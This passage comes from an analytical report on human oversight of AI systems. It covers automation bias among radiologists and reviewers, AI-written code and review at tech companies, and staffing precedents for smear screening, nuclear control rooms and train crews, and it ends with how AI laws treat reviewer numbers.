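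Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in finding problems in them. Its 31.3% figure is also ambiguous, because it could be the increase in the number of unreviewed changes or in their share of all changes. Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 changes a month, 100 of them unreviewed, and now merges 1,500. If the number rose by 31.3%, the unreviewed share fell from 10% to about 9%. If the share rose by 31.3%, it is now about 13%, or 197 changes a month. Osmani's explanation fits the second reading better. On either reading, more code reaches the product without a colleague's review.

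The longer reviews may not mean that people are reading more carefully, because the time may include days when a change sat waiting. Some changes never get a proper reading. Osmani mentions a 2026 paper in which 38% of agents' rejected changes failed because the reviewer had abandoned them. An overloaded team can therefore let bad changes through and also fail to merge good ones.

Faros found that incidents per change more than tripled, whereas Meta's figures imply that they more than halved. Meta counted only major incidents, and it may divide its work into smaller changes than other companies do. These two sources don't establish whether a typical AI-written change is more likely to break something.

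### Software that reviews the software

Many companies now use AI to review code as well as write it. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involves an AI agent. Osmani reports that the share of changes at Anthropic that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its own review tool, and that its engineers marked under 1% of the tool's findings as wrong.

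This is a real increase in checking, but it doesn't show that people read more code, and it may lead them to read less. In another issue of *The Pulse*, Gergely reports hearing from engineers that colleagues often approve a change if the AI reviewer leaves no serious comments. Engineers who still review as carefully as before feel overloaded. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with automation bias in people who are short of time. If reviewers rely on the AI this way, the company's records would still show a human approval for every change.

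Other companies use triage. Uber has a tool that estimates the risk of each change and shows engineers which ones deserve extra attention. Osmani does something similar with open-source projects, spending a few minutes on changes the AI rates as safe and much longer on those it flags as dangerous. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now works alone, has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans for 20 to 30 agents, relies on an automated check before merging, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani thinks this can make sense for someone working alone, but that a team with many users would run into the problems Faros measured.

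### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level.

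People can't read 45 times as much code. If Anthropic's engineers spent as much time on review as they did in 2024, code that once got an hour of reading would now get 80 seconds. They write much less code by hand now, so they have more time for review, but even six times as much review time would allow only eight minutes. Software must therefore do most of the detailed reading, unless much of the new code doesn't need to be read.

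Google DeepMind reported in the same month that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't show what share of the changes went unreviewed, because steering is different from reviewing. An engineer can tell an agent what to build, correct it once and merge the result without reading it. A person may also have reviewed some of the other 12% after an agent wrote them unaided.

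These figures also leave out the AI companies' other oversight staff, such as the people who test models for dangerous abilities before release and those who investigate misuse. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026. To tell whether AI is shrinking such teams, outsiders would need regular counts of their staff and of the models, incidents and changes they handle.

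A company can easily drop a count like this from one report to the next. Meta's privacy report covering 2024 began by saying that over 3,000 people focused primarily on privacy. The introduction to the next edition leaves out that number and says that "everyone at Meta" is responsible for privacy.

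## Can a smaller team still catch the AI's errors?

A company can publish how many people check its AI's decisions without revealing how many of the AI's mistakes they catch. In experiments, even experienced reviewers miss many AI mistakes, and a smaller team working faster will probably miss more. But if the AI is also improving, the total number of wrong decisions can fall even while the team catches a smaller share of the AI's mistakes.

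### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people find it hard to supervise machines. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever a computer can do and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

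Bainbridge thought automation made people worse at both monitoring and taking over. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators who rarely control the plant themselves get out of practice, and in an emergency they may have too little time to work out what is happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

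A more basic problem was that operators had to check the decisions of a computer their employer had installed because it made better decisions than they did. Making operators keep a log didn't guarantee their attention, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A moderator who clicks "confirm" all day can likewise approve decisions without noticing what they are.

Moderators and radiologists have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators because they can open a case and judge it from scratch. Whether they do depends on how the AI presents its answer, how often the AI is wrong, and how much time the reviewers have.

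### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
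|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' performance when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The ratings were evidently difficult, since even the most experienced group got nearly one in five wrong when the AI's suggestion was right. But experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong, so an employer that replaces senior reviewers with cheaper junior ones could catch far fewer of the AI's errors, even with the same headcount.

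In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers did better with false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without AI. Both changes mean they recalled fewer women, so they may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which always used AI. Eye-tracking gave some support for automation bias, because the readers' eyes stopped at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers (0.44 against 0.47). The researchers called it a pilot study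 and urged caution in interpreting it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

A second reader might not restore the lost detection, because two people who see the same reassuring AI result will tend to miss the same cancers. If one reader finds 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, two would find about 63% between them if they judged independently. The Stockholm hospital avoids the AI's influence by having its radiologist read each scan before seeing the AI's result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

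Changing what the software shows reviewers may also help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed the AI in 36.1% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. The rate fell to 17.8% when the software added heatmaps of the image areas behind its recommendation. Dratsch told RSNA that making reviewers feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias.

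Hiding doubtful predictions seems less effective. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction. When the software withheld the wrong predictions, they reached 55%. They became more likely to withhold treatment from patients who needed it, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. So when triage software passes an uncertain case to a person without a prediction, it may still influence the decision.

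AI can still make reviewers better overall. With AI, 60 general radiologists detected cancer about as often as breast specialists, according to Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026). This is compatible with Taib's result. Suppose that an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers and helps a radiologist find 85 of those instead of 75. Of the ten it doesn't flag, the radiologist finds four instead of the seven they would have found without AI. The radiologist finds 89 cancers in total instead of 82, but catches fewer of the AI's errors.

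### Trusting the AI too little

Reviewers also reject good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet the radiologists did no better on average with its help. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their assessments.

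Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. A radiologist who notices a shadow and then learns that the AI predicts pneumonia may count the two as separate evidence, although the prediction may be based on the same shadow. AI help improved the assessments when the AI's prediction was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment, also finds that people give AI advice too little weight.

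The findings that radiologists follow an AI's mistakes and that they trust it too little are compatible, because even someone who gives a good but imperfect adviser the right amount of weight will sometimes follow its bad advice. Dratsch and Taib measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how well people use it across all cases.

Agarwal and colleagues think most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. An employer that followed this advice would need fewer radiologists, and nobody would check the cases given to the AI alone.

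People's trust in the software may change as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to flag blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully.

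Agreement rates alone can't show a manager which of these explanations is correct. One group of radiologists opened previews of only 8% of the AI's alerts and another opened 45%, but both groups agreed with the AI on 81% of the clots it flagged. The first group may have largely ignored the AI while the second examined its findings closely.

### Errors that almost never come up

The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch's experiment and 47% of those in Taib's. Reviewers at work usually see far fewer errors. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer reads 60 a day, an error comes up about three times a week. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer may go more than three weeks without seeing one.

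Each correct suggestion in those weeks gives the reviewer another reason to check the next one less closely. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked well for a long time. So better software could lower the catch rate even if the employer kept every reviewer and gave them as much time as before.

People searching images for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Triage makes cancers less rare by removing the scans least likely to contain them, but the effect is small. As the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), removing half of all screening mammograms raises the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

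*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the study that Hall's article covers, found a more encouraging effect on attention. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked longer at the areas that contained cancer and were about 4% better at telling suspicious scans from harmless ones, without taking more time. But half of the women screened had cancer, so the study can't show how AI affects attention when almost none do.

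### Less time for each case

A smaller team has to spend less time on each case unless the software reduces the number of cases people must review. None of the experiments above gave one group of reviewers half as much time as another, so they can't show how many more errors a hurried team would miss.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provide some evidence from everyday work. The hospital system's total number of lung scans grew by 16%, while the number per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. If these figures cover the same periods, about 40% fewer radiologists read these scans in a typical month. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring about giving the work to fewer people. But ten scans a month is not many, and the other radiologists may have been busy with different scans. Death rates would also barely change if radiologists missed a few more clots.

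The MASAI trial doesn't show the effect of hurrying either, because its radiologists saved time by dropping second reads.

The AI's warnings may also use up some of the time employers hoped to save. In Taib's study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without any AI prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Lowering the AI's threshold for flagging would make it miss fewer cancers but give readers more prompts to examine.

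### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the rejections in batches.

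At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, which is how long one person spends reviewing in a month in the earlier examples. On paper, a doctor decided every one of these rejections, so the unreviewed share was zero.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the process didn't deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. Even so, a patient whose insurer rejects a claim may have to pay the bill.

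Cigna's point about simple software doesn't help much either. The doctor's signature adds nothing if matching the codes is enough to settle a claim, and if it isn't enough, nobody can find the reason for a mismatch in 1.2 seconds. Hiring more doctors wouldn't have improved this process unless Cigna had also given them time to open the files.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after its introduction. Beforehand, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients.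 In the three months after a familiarisation period, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. It would be surprising if the 19 doctors had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months, since all were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice. In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI. That is still below the original rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

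Time pressure is another possible explanation, and it matters more for staffing. The doctors did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. If the doctors hurried, the study may have measured time pressure as much as loss of skill, but nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also raises the missing inspection times, along with differences between the patients in the two periods.

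In contrast, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no decline in detection without AI. It analysed 4,712 patients and followed doctors' results for three years at a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered only one centre, but three years is a much more realistic period for skills to fade.

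Most evidence favours the software while it is switched on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues think part of that gap could come from doctors who had grown used to AI and did worse without it. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI also increased detection in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. A clinic that always has the software on might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill, but a review team needs that skill to notice when the software is wrong.

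People who learn the job with AI may be more at risk than those who learned it beforehand. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a three-month randomised trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers. Junior lawyers gained most while they had AI, but after the researchers took it away, almost all of the lasting improvement was among senior lawyers. Much of the juniors' gain therefore seems to have depended on having the tool.

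### When people make good work worse

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a randomised trial at Yale, gives a different reason to doubt the value of human involvement. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models, and expert graders marked the results out of 7. On writing and analysis tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 4.34.

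The researchers also had the models do these tasks without a person. Stronger models got better grades, and the best averaged more than 6. But people averaged only about 4.35 whether they used the strongest models or weak ones. They improved the weak models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

The participants earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or above, so many of those with the best models could probably have earned it by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. The trial doesn't measure how often reviewers catch an AI's errors, because participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot instead of reviewing finished AI work, and some may have got poor answers because they asked poor questions. But it does show that adding a person to a strong AI system can make the result worse, even when that person has a financial reason to do well.

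### Total errors or the share caught?

An invented example shows why people disagree about smaller teams. An organization's AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases a month. Ten reviewers, with six minutes per case, catch 60 of them. Five reviewers, with three minutes per case, catch 30. The AI then improves and makes 40 errors a month. The table shows the results if each team keeps catching the same share of errors.

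| Arrangement | AI errors | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, old AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Five reviewers, old AI | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Five reviewers, better AI | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Ten reviewers, better AI | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| No reviewers, better AI | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With the better AI, five reviewers catch 30% of its errors, compared with the original team's 60%, but only 28 wrong decisions get through instead of 40. If only total errors matter, the organization has improved its service and halved its review costs. If it dismissed all the reviewers, 40 wrong decisions would get through, the same number as at the start.

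Reviewers can also add errors by overturning correct decisions. With the better AI, ten reviewers catch 24 errors, but they could also wrongly change any of the 9,960 correct decisions. If they change more than about one in 400 of these, they add more errors than they catch. Merali's results suggest that this could realistically happen. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, also argues that the human is often the weak point.

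This is a strong argument for accepting a lower catch rate, but not necessarily for cutting the team. The improvement from 40 errors to 28 came entirely from the software. With all ten reviewers, the organization would have let through only 16, so the cut adds 12 wrong decisions a month. That might be acceptable if they are spam posts, but terrible if they are missed cancers.

### What if the AI fails in a new way?

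The opposing view is that an organization needs reviewers for periods when the AI stops performing as usual. A software update can change thousands of decisions overnight, while a tired reviewer affects only one queue.

Suppose an update adds 400 errors of a new kind in one month. If the catch rates stay the same, five reviewers catch 120 of these and ten catch 240, so the larger team prevents 120 more wrong decisions. But even the smaller team should notice that something has changed, because it normally catches only 12 errors a month.

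A smaller failure is harder to notice. If the update adds 20 errors, all in one uncommon type of case, five reviewers would catch 18 errors that month instead of 12, which could easily be chance. Ten would catch 36 instead of 24, which should look more suspicious. If the software decides all such cases without human review, neither team would catch any of the 20 errors.

Reviewers may also be worse at catching new errors than familiar ones. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She proposes testing the software regularly on a separate set of cases. That could detect many failures more cheaply than five extra reviewers, though the test set might not include the type of case the AI has started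 to get wrong.

A larger team matters more once someone has noticed the failure and switched the AI off. If judging a case without AI takes 12 minutes, ten reviewers can handle half of the monthly caseload and five can handle a quarter. An insurer might be able to let claims wait a few weeks, but a social network can't leave threats unread that long. It needs spare reviewers, or at least former ones it can call back quickly.

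The remaining reviewers also need to be able to do the work without the AI. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. An employer that cuts its team because the AI is reliable may therefore have to spend part of the savings on paying reviewers to practise judging cases without it.

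## How would a minimum staffing rule work?

An employer has little reason to pay for spare reviewers or for practice without the AI while the AI works well, but a law could require both. Governments already set minimum staffing or maximum workloads for some jobs where a tired or hurried person can miss something rare, such as screening cervical smears and running a nuclear reactor. Laws on AI mostly require competent overseers and let the employer decide how many.

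### Crews, ratios and caps

A minimum staffing rule can require a fixed crew, meaning a set number of people for each machine, shift or site, like the two pilots on an airliner. Or it can set a ratio of staff to cases. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care and one for every five on an ordinary medical or surgical ward. A rule can also cap the workload of each reviewer instead of setting numbers for the whole team.

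These designs can have very different effects on a review team. In the earlier staffing example, a million cases arrive each month, people review 10% of them, and 100 reviewers each handle 1,000 cases at six minutes a case. Suppose the law required either at least 100 reviewers, at least one reviewer for every 10,000 cases that arrive, or at most 1,000 reviews per person each month. The table shows the smallest team each rule would allow after various changes.

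| Change | Reviewers the work needs | Fixed crew | Ratio | Workload cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts halve the time per review | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI decides the easy 80% of reviewed cases | 47 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Twice as many cases arrive | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

With a cap of c cases per reviewer, the staffing formula gives a minimum team of N = Vs/c. This minimum doesn't depend on t, the time per case, so the employer can't cut the team by making people read faster. In the first row, each of the 100 reviewers still has six minutes per case, although a case now takes three.

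In the second row, the cap would allow too few reviewers. Only 20,000 cases a month still reach people, so 20 reviewers would satisfy it, but these are the hard cases, which take 14 minutes each. To leave enough time for them, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 430 cases per reviewer a month, or count each hard case as more than one.

The fixed-crew and ratio rules would both keep 100 people in that row, but neither would require anyone to read the cases the AI has decided. In the third row, the fixed-crew rule would let 100 people rush through twice as many cases.

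### 100 slides a day

The closest precedent for a cap on AI-assisted review is an American rule for people who screen cervical smears. A screener uses a microscope to search many thousands of cells on a slide for the few that might be cancerous or turn into cancer. Most slides are normal, as most mammograms are.

In 1988, Congress ordered a limit on how many slides laboratory screeners could read. The Wall Street Journal had reported the year before that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and that some screeners read far more slides than experts thought safe.

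The current text is in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* (2026), part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to a screener's combined work at all laboratories, so taking a second job doesn't raise it.

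Laboratories must not use the maximum as a "performance target". A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on how accurate the screener's readings prove to be when someone else checks them, and reassess it at least every six months. Before patients get their results, an experienced colleague rechecks at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative. The sample must include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

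These checks give only a rough idea of how good a screener is. Suppose a screener calls 80 slides a day negative, and 0.5% of those are abnormal. Over 120 working days, the laboratory rechecks 960 of the 9,600 slides and finds about five mistakes. That is too few for the supervisor to tell whether this screener is better than a colleague with eight.

States can set stricter limits. *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, has a limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or 100 if the total includes other kinds of slide. A screener who read 80 cervical slides in an eight-hour day would have an average of six minutes for each.

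### When a machine looks first

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager, which picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing suspicious there, they can skip the rest of the slide. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA limited screeners using the imager to 200 slides a day, and later set a limit of 170 for those using a competing machine, FocalPoint.

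The regulation still has a cap of 100 slides, and for automated devices it only requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the regulation, applied the old cap to work done with the new machines by using a counting rule. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine picked, as one if the screener examines the whole slide without the machine's help, and as one and a half if the screener does both.

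If a screener has to do both for 20% of slides, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit is about 142 slides a day. If no slide needs a full look, the screener can do 200 in eight hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. So the regulators allowed each screener to handle up to twice as many patients when a machine examines the slides first.

The FDA gave an older machine, AutoPap, more autonomy, allowing it in 1998 to file up to a quarter of slides as needing no human review. That set a legal limit on the share of slides left unreviewed, which a workload cap doesn't do.

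### Do screeners near the limit miss more?

Smear screening provides some of the evidence on hurried reviewers that the radiology experiments lacked. In 2010 Elsheikh and colleagues reported that screeners using the ThinPrep imager became significantly less accurate when their workload rose above 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such machines average fewer than 70 slides a day per screener.

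The study was small, but the workloads it found harmful were well below the FDA's limit of 200, which suggests that the regulators overestimated how much the machine helps. The study doesn't show whether 100 is the right limit for someone working without a machine. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by letting each content moderator handle twice as many posts because an AI had scored them first.

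The cap didn't guarantee screeners' jobs either. American guidelines moved from yearly smears to one every three years for most women, so screeners had fewer slides to read. That lowered V in the formula, which lowered the minimum legal team size.

### The control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum crew for control rooms in July 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misunderstood what the reactor was doing. A plant with one working reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. NRC's *Task HF1* describes the research meant to determine the right crew size, which included analyses of operators' tasks, estimates of accident risk and a survey of crews in the US and abroad.

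The regulation's table of crew sizes (10 CFR 50.54(m)) stops at three reactors. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. It argued that the reactors could shut down and cool themselves without help, so operators would have much less to do in an emergency. NuScale tested this by putting crews through demanding scenarios in a control room simulator. The NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for all 12 reactors and then, in 2021, a minimum of three.

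That is a quarter of a person per reactor, compared with four at a conventional single-reactor plant. The tests covered the tasks the crew would have to do, so the NRC didn't have to wait for accidents at small plants before deciding. But the tests were simulations, and nobody has yet run a 12-reactor NuScale plant.

The NRC has since made this approach part of Part 53, its rules for new reactors. According to the NRC's guidance, applicants can propose their own minimum crew, including its members' positions and qualifications. The staffing rules in the eCFR also require applicants to explain how the operators on shift would get an engineer's help with a problem their procedures and training don't cover. Once the NRC approves the plan, the plant must keep that crew until it has closed for good and removed its fuel from the reactor. Plants under the older rules can ask for an exemption, which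 the NRC assesses using its *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*.

### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives the train, and the conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads now run trains with one person, but the largest still use at least two on their main lines.

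The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a minimum crew of two for trains in 2016. Three years earlier, an oil train with a one-person crew had derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people, though Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that the crew's size had contributed. The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019 because it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal, and the FRA adopted a two-person rule in April 2024, although it still had no such data.

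The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* makes two-person crews the default, with exceptions. Small and regional railroads can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They can also start new one-person operations that carry no hazardous materials. In both cases they must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety rules and fit a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding.

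The largest railroads must apply for permission to use a one-person crew, as must any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one. They have to submit a detailed risk assessment. The public has 60 days to comment on it, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days. It approves a one-person crew only if that would be "as safe or safer" than two people. The railroad then has to report its safety data every year.

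The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026 by two votes to one, so it remains in force. Congress may also write the requirement into law. In May, a committee of the House of Representatives voted 54–11 to add a rail safety measure to a transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The measure includes two-person crews. If Congress passed it, a future FRA would find it much harder to drop the requirement.

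### What the laws on AI require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

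These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 contains one staffing number. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. In effect, this makes double reading compulsory. But the rule doesn't set a minimum time for each check, so two people could each confirm a match in a second.

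Many of the shrinking review teams do work that these articles don't cover. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out content moderation and exempts software that detects financial fraud.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints about removals under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It doesn't specify how many staff, and the number needed depends heavily on what counts as supervision. EU users contested 165 million decisions in two years. Together, platforms would need about 2,300 reviewers if each complaint took two minutes and each reviewer had 6,000 minutes a month for the work, but only about 23 if checking 1% of the software's answers were enough.

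Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary for a health insurer, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed rejections in batches at 1.2 seconds each, which would be hard to defend under that law. But the law doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum number of doctors, so an insurer could give its doctors one minute per file and argue that they had considered everything relevant.

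So only the AI Act sets a number of people, and only for biometric identification. None of the three laws caps a reviewer's workload.

### Do staffing floors protect safety or jobs?

Critics of the train-crew rule see it mainly as job protection. SMART-TD, a union for train crews, called the court's decision "a major victory for railroad safety", according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. But its members' jobs were also at stake. Bloomberg Law reports that President Trump backed the rail bill while seeking union support for Republicans before the midterm elections. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

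In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch pointed out that the FRA hadn't named any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. The FRA cited a rise of over 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But it didn't connect this rise to crew size, and one-person crews are an unlikely explanation because the largest railroads run their main lines with two people.

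The majority thought the FRA had enough other evidence. Automatic systems can now prevent some collisions and derailments, but the FRA listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and these systems don't. It also had research on how crew members notice each other's mistakes, and thousands of public comments. A former engineer described a small child on the track who didn't react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child, who survived. Citing an earlier ruling, the judges held that regulators can act before they have accident statistics.

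With so little data, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2019 the FRA took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require two-person crews, and in 2024 it required them unless a railroad could show that a one-person crew was as safe. The 2024 approach seems right for a train full of crude oil, because a single accident can kill dozens of people, but it would be harder to justify for a team that reviews spam.

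Unions can want minimum staffing for their members' sake and still be right about safety. But for making review work safer, a workload cap is usually better than a fixed crew size, because it protects the time available for each case and lets the team shrink when there are fewer cases.

### What a floor costs

The FRA estimated that its rule would cost railroads $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It left out wages because the largest railroads already ran their trains with two people. The railroads replied that their biggest cost would be losing the chance to save money with smaller crews. The court wasn't persuaded, since railroads can still apply to use one person. But the railroads have a point about staffing minimums in general, because a minimum set at today's level costs little at first and more as technology improves. They also say that the broader rail safety bill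 would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

Whether a cap on review is worth its cost depends on the errors it prevents. In the running example, a cap of 1,000 cases a month keeps 50 reviewers whom the employer would otherwise dismiss. They cost €5.4 million a year if each costs as much as a Dutch money-laundering investigator (€108,000). If a hurried team of 50 lets through 400 more wrong decisions a month than a team of 100, as assumed earlier, each error prevented costs €1,125. That would be well worth spending to prevent a missed cancer, but far too much for a spam post.

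A cap can also backfire, because it makes each human review more expensive and so gives the employer a reason to let software decide more cases alone. If the employer in the example halves the share of cases that people see, from 10% to 5%, it can employ 50 reviewers and still comply. A cap therefore needs a second rule about which cases a person has to see.

### Do floors freeze old methods?

When the FRA withdrew its first proposal in 2019, it argued that a crew rule would hold back automation that could prevent accidents. Old rules do tend to fit new technology badly. For example, the smear cap predates the ThinPrep imager, and the nuclear staffing table did not cover 12 reactors.

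In both cases the regulators allowed the new technology without scrapping the rule. But the counting rule for smears shows that they can also loosen a staffing minimum too much. A regulator under pressure from manufacturers may accept that a machine halves the work before anyone has checked whether people using it still find as many abnormal slides.

### Complying without paying attention

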